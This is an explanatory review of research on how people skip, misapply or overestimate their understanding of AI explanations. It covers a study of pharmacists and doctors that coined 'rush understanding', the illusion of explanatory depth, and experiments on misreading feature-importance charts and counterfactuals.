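# Superficial and Rushed Understanding of AI Explanations

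## What does it mean to understand an AI explanation?

AI systems now advise doctors and judges on decisions that people used to make alone, such as diagnosing a patient or releasing a defendant before trial. The person usually has the final say, so they must decide in each case whether to follow the advice. An AI explanation is information presented with the advice that is meant to show why the system gave it, or why it is right. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of it grew out of the hope that people who can see the reasons will follow good advice and reject bad advice.

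That hope depends on people reading the explanation and taking what they need from it, and often they don't. Some skip or skim it, and others read it but overestimate how much they have understood. Either habit may lead people to follow wrong advice, but neither is the same as following it. A pharmacist may ignore the reasons on her screen and still catch a mistake because of her training, or she may study them closely and be persuaded of something false.

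### One prescription, five explanations

The running example is a pharmacist who checks that each prescription serves its clinical purpose and fits the patient's profile and history. Here, an AI tool has already marked each prescription "confirm" or "reject" and attached reasons, as in the mock-up that Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) built for *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, a study of doctors and pharmacists. The pharmacist is checking a prescription for a 71-year-old man with poor kidney function. It orders the standard dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, and the tool has marked it "reject".

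The mock-up displayed five common kinds of explanation. For this patient, with made-up details, they might read as follows:

- Local (why this case came out as it did): "Reject, mainly because of the low kidney result and partly because of the patient's age."
- Global (how the model works in general): "Across all prescriptions, blood tests carry the most weight, then dose, then age."
- Example-based: "Here are three earlier prescriptions for similar patients, all rejected."
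- Counterfactual (what would have changed the result): "The advice would have been 'confirm' at half the dose."
- Confidence: "Certainty in 'reject': 82%."

These give her different information. The global explanation contains nothing about this patient, and the confidence figure gives no reason for the model's label. The counterfactual shows only that the model would have produced a different label at half the dose, and that label could also be wrong. It is easy to mistake this for medical advice that half the dose would be safe for this man.

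### Four things she might understand

If the pharmacist now says she understands the explanation, she could mean several things, and a researcher would have to test each differently.

She might mean that she understands the words, for example that 82% is the model's certainty in its label and not the patient's chance of harm, and that "most weight" for blood tests does not mean the tool ignores everything else. A researcher can test this by asking her to paraphrase the explanation, or answer comprehension questions about it, while it is still on the screen.

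Understanding the model's behaviour requires more of the pharmacist. To test this, the researcher asks her to predict what the tool will recommend for a new prescription, with the advice hidden, or whether the label on the old prescription will change if the patient's age does. A pharmacist who has noticed that the tool rejects nearly every prescription for patients over seventy understands its behaviour very well, even if those rejections are wrong. A single local explanation gives her little basis for such predictions, since "low kidney result" doesn't specify how low the result must be to affect the tool's advice.

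The patient needs this piece of advice to be right. To test whether the clinician can tell right advice from wrong, a researcher needs a mixture of both and correct answers from an independent source. Even if the clinician can tell them apart, the explanation may not have helped, because she may have relied on her training and never looked at it. A fair test therefore compares people who have the explanation with people who don't. People may also miss the useful parts of an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from the features that people trusted.

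Finally, understanding an explanation includes knowing its limits, meaning what it leaves out. The five lines above don't include which hospitals' records the model learned from, whether it had last week's test results, or how often an "82%" turns out to be correct. A researcher can test for this by asking questions that can't be answered from the explanation. The right response is "I can't tell from this", and a participant who confidently answers every question fails the test.

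A person can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The pharmacist may paraphrase the local explanation perfectly and have no idea what the tool will do with the next patient. She may predict the tool's every output and still be unable to say whether it is right about this man's kidneys. Asking her to rate her understanding on a scale from one to seven measures what she believes about it rather than any of the four, and that belief is worth knowing mainly when there is a test score to compare it with.

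### Trust, and what people do with advice

The hospital wants the pharmacist to rely on the tool when it is reliable and to resist it when it isn't. That aim is older than explainable AI. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. Trust calibration means adjusting trust to match how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less.

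Researchers define a good match differently. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), several in the automation field define appropriate trust as agreement between how well people think a system performs and how well it does perform. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* states a stricter condition, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. If the pharmacist believes the tool is right four times in five because she likes the screen layout, and it happens to be right that often, her trust matches its performance by luck and would stay the same if a software update made the tool worse. Her trust meets the first definition but not the causal condition. The causal condition also fits the purpose of explanations better, because they are supposed to give the person acting on the advice some information about its quality.

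Researchers mostly observe reliance, which is behaviour, because trust is an attitude that they can't observe directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure both, collects definitions that fit in a small table.

| | Pharmacist follows the advice | Pharmacist rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, the usual sign of undertrust |
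| Advice is wrong | Overreliance, the usual sign of overtrust | Appropriate rejection |

The two rows should be kept separate. If the tool is right about 80 prescriptions in 100 and the pharmacist always follows it, she gets 80 right, which may well be more than she would alone, and her under-reliance is zero. But she also lets through all 20 of the tool's mistakes. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system, and a study that reported only her accuracy, or only how often she agreed with the tool, would not show this.

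Studies also count responses to wrong advice in different ways, which makes their rates hard to compare. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases in which the AI was wrong and the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and defines overreliance as the share in which the user then switched. This measure needs an answer-first design, in which the user answers before seeing the AI's advice and may then revise. *AI, Take the Wheel* counts people who were right at first and then followed wrong advice. That happened 1.7% of the time, while people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. In an advice-first design, where the user sees the AI's advice before answering, researchers can record that a user agreed with a wrong recommendation but cannot tell whether the user would have made the same mistake unaided.

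Even a clear case of overreliance is only indirect evidence of overtrust. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, following it in one of the five cases where it is wrong may still have been reasonable. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) argues that people may adopt an incorrect suggestion because they overestimate the AI's judgement or because they underestimate their own. A newly qualified pharmacist, for example, might have a fairly accurate view of the tool and still defer to it whenever it disagrees with them.

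For similar reasons, what people report about their trust can differ from how they act. A questionnaire measures a pharmacist's general impression of the tool, but she decides whether to rely on it for each prescription. She may follow a tool she rates poorly because she has no other way to check, or overrule one she rates highly because she knows the patient. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers do not learn about appropriate reliance by measuring trust. They found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of those tested novices, so evidence about people with a pharmacist's training is scarcer than the size of the field might suggest.

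### Time limits and the feeling of hurry

Time pressure is the strain of having, or feeling one has, too little time for a task. A time limit alone does not produce it. A pharmacist with ten minutes for a two-minute check has no reason to hurry, but one who has no deadline may still feel rushed when customers are waiting.

Experimenters usually impose a time limit and hope that participants feel rushed. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, gave 109 final-year medical students and clinicians three, six or nine minutes to search the medical literature for the answer to each question. To check whether participants felt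 rushed, the researchers asked them whether the time had been enough. They then sorted the answers into high, medium and low time pressure by that rating rather than by the time limit.

Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity*, point out that time pressure also requires a driver to believe it is important to finish in time. Their simulator included a recorded passenger who complained about being late. In the thesis *Do I have enough time?*, everyone had ten minutes for a 30-item test, but some were told that this was enough time and others that it wasn't. This made no difference to their performance or the time they spent on items, so telling people that they are short of time may not be enough to change how they work.

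For the size of the pressure there is a simple formula. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared three models of how hurried people expect to feel when they know how long a task takes and how long they have. The best fit was the relative difference:

(time required − time available) / time required

This ratio is the share of the needed time that is missing, so it is zero when there is just enough time and negative when there is time to spare. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Peta Masters and colleagues trace the result to a study of 197 people and multiply the ratio by a factor that converts it to the participants' rating scale. In the literature-search experiment, van der Vegt and colleagues used an average of 6.1 minutes per question, taken from earlier research. Under the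 three-minute limit, the ratio is (6.1 − 3) / 6.1, or about 0.51, so about half the time that a typical question needs was missing. The drivers had 80% of the time they had taken when unhurried, so their ratio was 0.2, or less for the fastest drivers because the time limit had a minimum.

The formula is based on participants' ratings of tasks they had only read about, so it captures the pressure people expect and not necessarily how they would behave. It does show how an explanation can add to that pressure, because reading it takes time. If the pharmacist needs 60 seconds to check a prescription and has 60 seconds, the ratio is zero. If the explanation takes another 30 seconds to read, the ratio rises to 0.33, and she can bring it back to zero by skipping the explanation.

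Psychologists often describe choices like hers with a model of two kinds of thinking, one fast and reliant on mental shortcuts, the other slow and effortful. The shortcuts are often useful, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but they also lead to systematic errors. The model is not a settled fact about the mind, and speed alone doesn't show which kind of thinking produced an answer. For example, a pharmacist with fifteen years' experience may correctly reject a prescription at a glance.

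## What did the study that named "rush understanding" find?

The term "rush understanding" comes from the study of doctors and pharmacists whose mock-up inspired the running example. Naiseh and colleagues published it in the magazine *Computer* in October 2021. They wanted to know why people given explanations still follow wrong advice and reject right advice. Earlier researchers had mostly compared kinds of explanation or ways of presenting them. The team thought this work often assumed that people would read each explanation and think about it, so they watched what people did.

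The study included 12 pharmacists and four doctors from three UK hospitals. Three quarters had at least five years' experience. Each participant reviewed ten invented patient cases. For each case, the mock-up showed a patient profile, a recommendation and one explanation. Each of the five kinds of explanation appeared twice, once with a correct recommendation and once with an incorrect one.

A cancer doctor helped design the cases so that the answers would not be obvious. *C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives a sample case from a related experiment on the same task. A 74-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer is taking a drug in 28-day cycles. Her doctors postpone treatment several times and lower the dose because her white-cell count keeps falling, then lower it again because she is exhausted. To check a prescription for a patient like her, a pharmacist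 has to compare it with months of blood results.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how practitioners use AI tools, and explained their interest in trust only afterwards. Participants said what they were thinking as they decided (a think-aloud protocol) while a researcher recorded them and took notes. The researcher then interviewed them about why they had done what they did. Each session took about an hour.

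Sixteen people worked through ten cases each, and the team sorted the resulting 160 interactions by whether the participant applied, skipped or misapplied the explanation. Participants applied it in 46% of interactions, or about 74, and skipped or misapplied it in the other 86 or so. That 54% describes how people used the explanations. It is not a rate of overreliance, because Naiseh and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong recommendations participants followed.

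### Why participants skipped explanations

In this study, skipping means making a decision without reading the explanation thoroughly, so just glancing at it counts as skipping. A companion paper, *Explainable recommendation*, describes one participant who could not remember a global explanation that she had skipped, and another who had skipped two explanations but still remembered their general point. The team found five reasons for skipping.

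Some participants were not curious. One participant, P5, said she was not really interested in the explanation and did not feel it could tell her anything new. P12 just wanted to know the result. When an explanation listed a lot of factors, participants fell silent, and the researchers took this as a sign of low curiosity. But the study depended on people talking, so it is hard to tell whether the silent participants were bored or concentrating.

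Others saw the explanation as an obstacle to finishing the task, and the study discusses time mainly in connection with this group. P12 liked the explanations but doubted they would work in practice, because doctors and pharmacists are "too busy to validate each decision with an explanation". P6 could not see how they would fit into everyday prescription screening. Both were talking about a normal working day, and neither said they had felt hurried during the study. The paper suggests that time constraints and multitasking could contribute to this kind of skipping. It also compares the skipping to the way people avoid online advertisements, which some psychologists explain as resistance to anything that seems to threaten their freedom to choose. The study did not measure time pressure or resistance.

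Participants also skipped explanations that they found redundant. P9 thought that the average pharmacist did not need to see all the factors, since some were "just simple rules". P6 dismissed a counterfactual explanation (the advice would have changed if the patient had been 29) on the grounds that everyone in the job already knew it. This may not be an error, since a pharmacist loses little by ignoring an explanation that contains nothing new to her. To show that skipping was a mistake, the researchers would need evidence that reading the explanation would have led to a better decision.

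Length and complexity also put people off. P11 ignored a global explanation, saying it might be useful but was not worth the effort to work out, and then read a shorter counterfactual one. P12 usually looked at only the first three or four values.

The last reason was lack of context, meaning participants could not connect the explanation to their work. P8 objected to a counterfactual explanation based on the patient being 50, because nobody can change a patient's age, and would have preferred one based on a blood test or something else a clinician can act on. P9 wanted to see how the patient's characteristics were related before judging whether a global explanation was valid for that case. P8 must have read the counterfactual to object to it, so "skipping" here seems to mean setting an explanation aside after reading at least part of it.

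### How participants misapplied explanations

In the other group of errors, people paid attention to the explanation but used it badly. The simplest cause was misinterpretation. When a global explanation gave blood tests a high weight, P2, a pharmacist, asked whether they should then screen all prescriptions on blood results alone, and concluded that the tool was biased. P9 thought 44% certainty was a good value, although with only two labels to choose from, a coin toss would do better. P2's mistake led him to distrust the tool, while P9 was wrongly reassured.

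The study lists mistrust as a separate cause. P8 wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked the explanation, P5 wanted to know which hospitals it covered, and P7 could not judge it without knowing whether it was up to date. These are good questions, because the explanations left that information out and noticing what an explanation leaves out is part of understanding it. The tool was also wrong in half of its recommendations, so a participant with little trust in it had a fairly accurate view of it. Such doubts could still lead someone to reject good advice, but the researchers do not report how often they did.

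Another cause was confirmatory search, which means looking only for information that supports what one already thinks. P4, a pharmacist looking at an example-based explanation, said they would look for examples they had already come across. According to the study, participants who did this ended up overconfident in their first idea.

Habit had a similar effect. Over the ten cases, participants lost interest in the details and began to overlook them, and P4 remarked that one explanation was similar to the one before. Because each kind of explanation appeared once with right advice and once with wrong advice, someone who treated the second as a repeat of the first could easily miss the difference. But an hour is a short time to form a habit, and tiredness or boredom might look the same to an observer. The study also counts overlooking an explanation as misapplying it, which is odd because it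 could just as well count as skipping it.

### What "rush understanding" means

The remaining cause of misapplication is rush understanding, the belief that one understands an explanation more deeply than one does. It became apparent in the interviews, where P4 said that after reading the explanations in the first two cases, they could predict how the AI worked in many cases. P7 was confident they could tell how it had worked. When the researcher asked about details and conclusions, they could not answer.

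Naiseh and colleagues treat this as a form of overconfidence. It also resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it. The researchers suggest that the explanations may contribute to the problem, because incomplete or simplified explanations give people little practice in judging their own understanding.

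The study provides no evidence that participants hurried. The researchers set no time limit and encouraged participants to think freely and make the best decisions they could. Participants also had to talk through their reasoning, which probably slowed them down. The researchers do not report how long anyone spent reading an explanation, so the study cannot show whether P4 and P7 read faster than participants who judged their own understanding accurately. Someone who studied an explanation for five minutes and still overestimated their understanding would also fit the definition, so "rush" is best taken to mean concluding too early that one has understood.

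The study proposes slowing users down so that they have a chance to reflect, and *Nudging through Friction* (Naiseh, Al-Mansoori and colleagues, 2021) develops this remedy into a design proposal. The idea is reasonable to test, but it doesn't follow from the interviews, because people who were free to take their time still overestimated what they knew.

It is also somewhat unclear what P4 and P7 had failed to understand. In the main paper, people overrate their understanding of the explanation, while the definition in *Explainable recommendation* refers to their understanding of the AI. These need different tests, and only a prediction test could check P4's claim that they could predict the tool. The interview questions that Naiseh lists in the thesis include requests to summarise why the tool made its recommendations and to explain a result in one's own words, but no request for a prediction.

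P4 might therefore have failed the questions and still predicted the tool's output quite well. The paper includes neither the failed answers nor a standard for marking them, so it is hard to know how difficult the questions were or how far short participants fell. The evidence that they overrated their ability to explain the tool is stronger than the evidence that they overrated their ability to predict its output.

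The evidence for the finding also comes from few people. The main paper quotes only P4 and P7 on rush understanding. The thesis adds P8, who said that a local explanation was easier to read when it grouped the patient's history into one value. Someone could find an explanation easier to read without overestimating anything.

P4 is also the only participant whom the main paper quotes on confirmatory search and on habit, so a single pharmacist illustrates three of the five causes of misapplication. The three may be connected. Someone who feels after two cases that they know how the tool works has little reason to read the third explanation closely, and may just check it for something familiar. Overestimating their understanding would then lead people to read too little. The quotations fit this explanation, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

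### How far the evidence goes

The study of 16 clinicians shows that trained people, not only novices, skip and misread explanations, but the sample is too small to show how common each behaviour is. The 160 interactions are also not independent, because each clinician contributed ten. If three clinicians had skipped every explanation, they would account for 30 of the roughly 86 that participants skipped or misapplied.

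The team stopped recruiting when the same themes kept coming up, a common rule in qualitative research. This gives some assurance that the list covers the main behaviours of similar clinicians using a similar mock-up, but not those of a pharmacist who has used a working tool for a year. Participants pointed out that they would normally talk to colleagues or see the patient before deciding, neither of which they could do in the study.

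One author did most of the sorting, and the others reviewed it in meetings. They report no measure of how often two people sorting separately would have put the same remark under the same heading. The fuller set of quotations in Naiseh's thesis suggests that they would sometimes have disagreed. P9's remark about simple rules appears there under two headings, as an example of an explanation getting in the way and of redundancy. P12 worried that a local explanation meant the tool would base most decisions on tumour size. This is close to P2's mistake about blood tests, but P12's remark is classed as skipping for lack of context and P2's as misinterpretation.

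The study called an error systematic only if it occurred with all five kinds of explanation and in all the scenarios. It reports that two errors, skipping and misapplying, met this standard. It doesn't break down the ten causes by kind of explanation, so a designer can't learn from it whether, say, confidence figures produce more rush understanding than counterfactuals do.

The study also had no comparison group. Every case came with an explanation, so the study cannot show whether participants would have decided better without one. In a separate experiment in the thesis, medical practitioners were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations when an explanation came with them, and Naiseh warns that explanations may lead to overreliance.

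The study's design can't support the paper's boldest claim, that users' errors were the main source, in this sample, of the trust calibration failures that led to wrong decisions. The researchers would have had to count the wrong decisions and trace them to their causes, and they report no such count. Attributing the errors to users is also doubtful. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a paper on how people misread explanations, cites research that separates system failures from user failures. Several of the ten causes belong at least partly to the system, since the mock-up's designers made some explanations long or obvious, or left out where the data came from.

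Naiseh and colleagues describe their sample as relatively small and say that nobody has yet tested whether the results generalise. They also note that thinking aloud does not reveal every thought behind a decision, since experts do some of their reasoning unconsciously. They call for long-term studies and more objective measures, possibly from experiments, to validate the results and to match the errors to kinds of explanation.

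Nobody seems to have run those experiments yet. The team next had eight other practitioners sketch better explanations, and their later papers mostly build on the list of errors or turn to other questions. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners, but compared kinds of explanation rather than the ten causes. Naiseh, Simkute and colleagues (2024), in *C-XAI*, developed the thesis's design method into a framework for designers. To test rush understanding, a researcher could ask people how well they expect to predict the tool's advice, then compare that with how well they predict it on new cases. Doing this with and without a time limit would show whether hurry widens the gap.

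Independent research supports the general pattern. *Explanation Navigator* summarises a series of studies in which people interpreted explanations in ways the designers had not intended. For example, data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models, and people without technical training generalised from an explanation of one case to the whole system.

The closest match to rush understanding comes from Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They found that people who read information into explanations that was not there were overconfident in their misinterpretations. The study was not designed to test the ten causes, but this is the same combination of misreading and overconfidence. People were also more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, so making an explanation easier to read may do little to prevent rush understanding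 and could even encourage it.

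## Why do people think they understand an explanation when they do not?

Psychologists described this kind of overconfidence well before anyone looked for it in AI users. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named it the illusion of explanatory depth, after asking people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most prone to the illusion, describes their procedure.

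Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation showing how each step led to the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. For example, someone who had rated their understanding of a zipper at five might have found, while writing the explanation, that they did not know what the slider does to the teeth.

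The drop in ratings is reliable but not always large. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports a shorter version of the experiment, in which 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the paper's test statistic.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so psychologists treat the illusion as more specific than general overconfidence. A person asked for the capital of Peru either has a name in mind or doesn't, but what a complete explanation of how a zipper works would include is much less obvious. People can also see and name a zipper's parts, and may mistake this for knowing how the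 parts work together. They may overestimate how much they will remember once the zipper is out of sight. They also rarely have to explain such things, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding.

People can easily make the same mistakes with an AI explanation, because it usually names a few parts of a complicated process and leaves out the rest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), an essay on overconfidence among researchers, suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

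### What a chart of one loan decision supports

Suppose that a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. The average estimate is 32%. The model puts this applicant at 61%, and the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer looks at a bar chart of feature importance, a feature being any piece of information the model uses. With made-up figures, the bars are:

- Missed payments: +20 points
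- Loan amount: +12 points
- Income: −3 points

The bars are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its members. For each feature, the method works out how much the prediction changes when that feature joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average of the changes. The bars then add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one:

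32 + 20 + 12 − 3 = 61

The officer can conclude little more than that, for this applicant, missed payments raised the estimate more than the loan amount did, and income lowered it slightly.

The +12 applies only to the amount the applicant asked for, and the chart doesn't show the risk for any other amount. Readers may still infer that a smaller loan would lower the risk, but the model may have learned that people with missed payments default even more often on small loans.

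She also can't infer that missed payments matter most for other applicants. Features can interact, so the same loan amount might raise one person's estimate and lower another's.

The chart also does not show that the refusal was right, because the bars break down the model's estimate, which may itself be wrong. The credit model in *Explanation Navigator* was correct 73% of the time, and the software could draw an equally tidy chart for any of its mistakes.

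### From single loans to the whole model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test whether people who see only explanations of single loans come to believe that they understand the whole model.

Participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the default risk. Red shading marked the details that raised an estimate and blue the details that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could view another 16 requests, or make up a request and see what the model predicted. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven features.

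Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online alone. Most in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the model from one to seven at several points. The researchers told them that a four meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and a seven meant also understanding the effects of particular values and how they might interact.

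After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked. They then took an eight-question test. In six questions they chose which of five ranges the model's estimate for a new request would fall into, and in the other two they picked the request with the highest or lowest estimate out of three. Finally they saw their results beside the model's answers. Average ratings changed as follows:

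| Rating given after | With a moderator | Online, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So they had learned something about the model, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly than they would have by guessing.

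In their first rating, after a few minutes of looking at predictions without explanations, the online group already placed their understanding above the level that meant knowing the relative importance of the features. Seeing the explanations raised their rating by 0.42 points. Their final rating was lower than the first, so the explanations seem to have enlarged an overestimate that people already had when they arrived or formed very quickly.

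Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how they generalised from single loans. One soon decided that credit history always matched the prediction, then found a request where it didn't. Others remembered, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. All six realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some expected each feature to push the estimate steadily in one direction, and when it didn't they called the model illogical.

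The online group spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group, although both had up to ten. The online group's predictions were further from the model's, and they were more confident in them. This would fit the idea that a quick look produces a stronger illusion. But the groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether anyone was watching, so the study can't show that the shorter time was responsible.

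### Which explanations people over-read

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer to a question. They showed four kinds of explanation to 200 UK crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were for an app that predicts a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The researchers used two models simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misreadings.

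For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to one. The other was about a related point the explanation left out, so the right response was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | Noticed what was missing | What the missing information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface (a map of how the prediction changes with two features) | 85% | about 24% | Whether those two features were the most important |
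| Feature importance (a bar chart for the whole model) | 68% | about 20% | Whether raising a feature would raise the risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | How important the two features it mentioned were |
| Model architecture (the full tree or equation) | 50% | about 27% | The impact of features, alone or combined |

The paper gives the 39% directly, and the other three figures in that column follow approximately from its regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would have identified the gap a third of the time, so people did worse than chance with every explanation except the counterfactual. They had a definite idea of what the picture meant, and it led them to a wrong answer. With the tree, for example, they tended to assume that the top feature was the most important, which isn't always true.

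The decision surface and the bar chart fit the study's general finding that people misread easy explanations most, since participants rated both as easy to understand and rarely saw their limits. The full model fits this finding less well. People found it hard and got only half of the first set of statements right, yet they were not significantly better at spotting what it left out than they were with the two easy explanations. Only the counterfactual differed significantly from the rest. Participants also judged different statements for each kind of explanation, and some gaps may have been harder to spot than others. The result shows that an explanation can be easy to read and still leave people with false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that ease causes those beliefs.

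People who understood what an explanation contained were no better at recognising what it left out. Participants spent about three minutes on each kind of explanation, and slightly longer on the bar chart than on the counterfactual, so haste does not explain why they read too much into the bar chart.

When the explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it didn't, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and the full model but not for the other two.

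Xuan and colleagues checked whether participants chose "cannot infer" simply because they were unsure, which would produce the same pattern without any overconfidence. The least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times out of eight compared with 1.88.

### Filling the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, studied how people arrive at these wrong answers. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a chart of feature importance for that applicant, a counterfactual, and a set of curves that each showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

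The researchers asked four questions about each explanation, including some whose answers it didn't contain. Participants mostly read the information in the explanation correctly. When the answer was missing, they rarely noticed, and reached one by assuming something about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine made the first mistake in the loan example, taking a negative bar to show which way the feature should change. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important ones. All nine judged a feature's importance by the shape of its curve. One reasoned that on-time payment "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But a steep curve means the score would change a lot if the payment record changed, and the applicant's actual record may have contributed very little.

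The researchers call such explanations leaky, a term adapted from software engineering. Every explanation hides some detail to keep things simple. It leaks when someone needs the hidden detail to know whether a conclusion follows. On this view, misunderstanding comes partly from the explanation and partly from the question a person wants it to answer. A bar chart may work well for one purpose but mislead someone who wants to know what to do next.

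Giving participants the missing information did not reliably help. When they saw all three explanations side by side, many stuck with the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered their questions with a suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never told them their earlier inferences were wrong.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and presents one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, one group used this chatbot, a second used a version that only said why the on-screen explanation couldn't answer the question, and a third had no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten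 questions about two new applicants without help. The correct response to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | No chatbot | Told why it can't be answered | Also shown a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements, though people who had used the full version still missed more than a third of the gaps. Their scores also rose on the questions that did have answers, from 67.6% to 80.4% with the feature importance chart. If they had merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, those scores should have fallen.

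Extra time is a more plausible objection, but it can't account for all of the gain. People with the full chatbot took about 16 minutes to finish the study, while those without a chatbot took about ten. The group that received only the reasons took almost as long as the full-chatbot group but learned less. Participants took the test straight after using the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson lasts.

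The conversations also suggest why misreading is so common. About three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from the explanation they were shown.

### Does a falling rating prove that there was an illusion?

Rozenblit and Keil's method relies on the assumption that when people lower their ratings, the first rating was too high, but ratings can fall for other reasons. Meyers and colleagues point out that people tend to score themselves higher the first time they answer a question than when they answer it again. Some people may also take the repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated. In two further experiments, the team included a control group who rated themselves twice without explaining anything in between. Trying to explain something still lowered people's ratings, so repetition alone does not account for the drop.

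But in their experiments, participants who tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual account, in which explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers, because part of the drop in reported knowledge may be a general loss of confidence. If so, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how far someone had overestimated their understanding of any one thing, including an AI model.

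People may also have been answering a different question when they gave their first rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) notes that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?" A person who rates their understanding of a wireless speaker six out of seven may be thinking of how to connect it to a phone, and the rating may be accurate for that. This is less of a concern in the loan study, where the researchers told people what the points on the scale meant.

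The test in that study was hard, though. Participants had to place the estimates of a 100-tree model within a band about 20 percentage points wide, and Chromik and colleagues write that people will probably never predict such models correctly. On average, participants missed by only a little over one band. Someone who rated themselves a four on the scale was claiming only a fair idea of which features mattered most, and they could have had that and still got most of the questions wrong. Being told "you predicted 2 out of 8" might then have led them to rate themselves too low. The study also had no group that rated themselves repeatedly without explaining anything or taking the test.

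The timing of the drops in ratings is better evidence of an illusion. In the moderated group, 48% lowered their rating after writing their account of the model, before they saw any test questions. In the online group, average ratings hardly changed during the writing or the test and fell only when participants saw their results. If the difficulty of the questions had lowered the ratings, it should have done so during the test, but participants got about two thirds of the answers wrong and didn't seem to notice.

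Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy is a more direct check than seeing whether their ratings fall. Xuan and colleagues found that when the explanation contained the answer, participants were right 64% of the time on average and rated their confidence at 72 out of 100. When it didn't, they were right only about 28% of the time, but their confidence was still 67. The gap between 28 and 67 may not be exact, because not everyone treats a 0 to 100 scale as a percentage. But repeated rating can't explain why accuracy fell by more than half while confidence barely changed.

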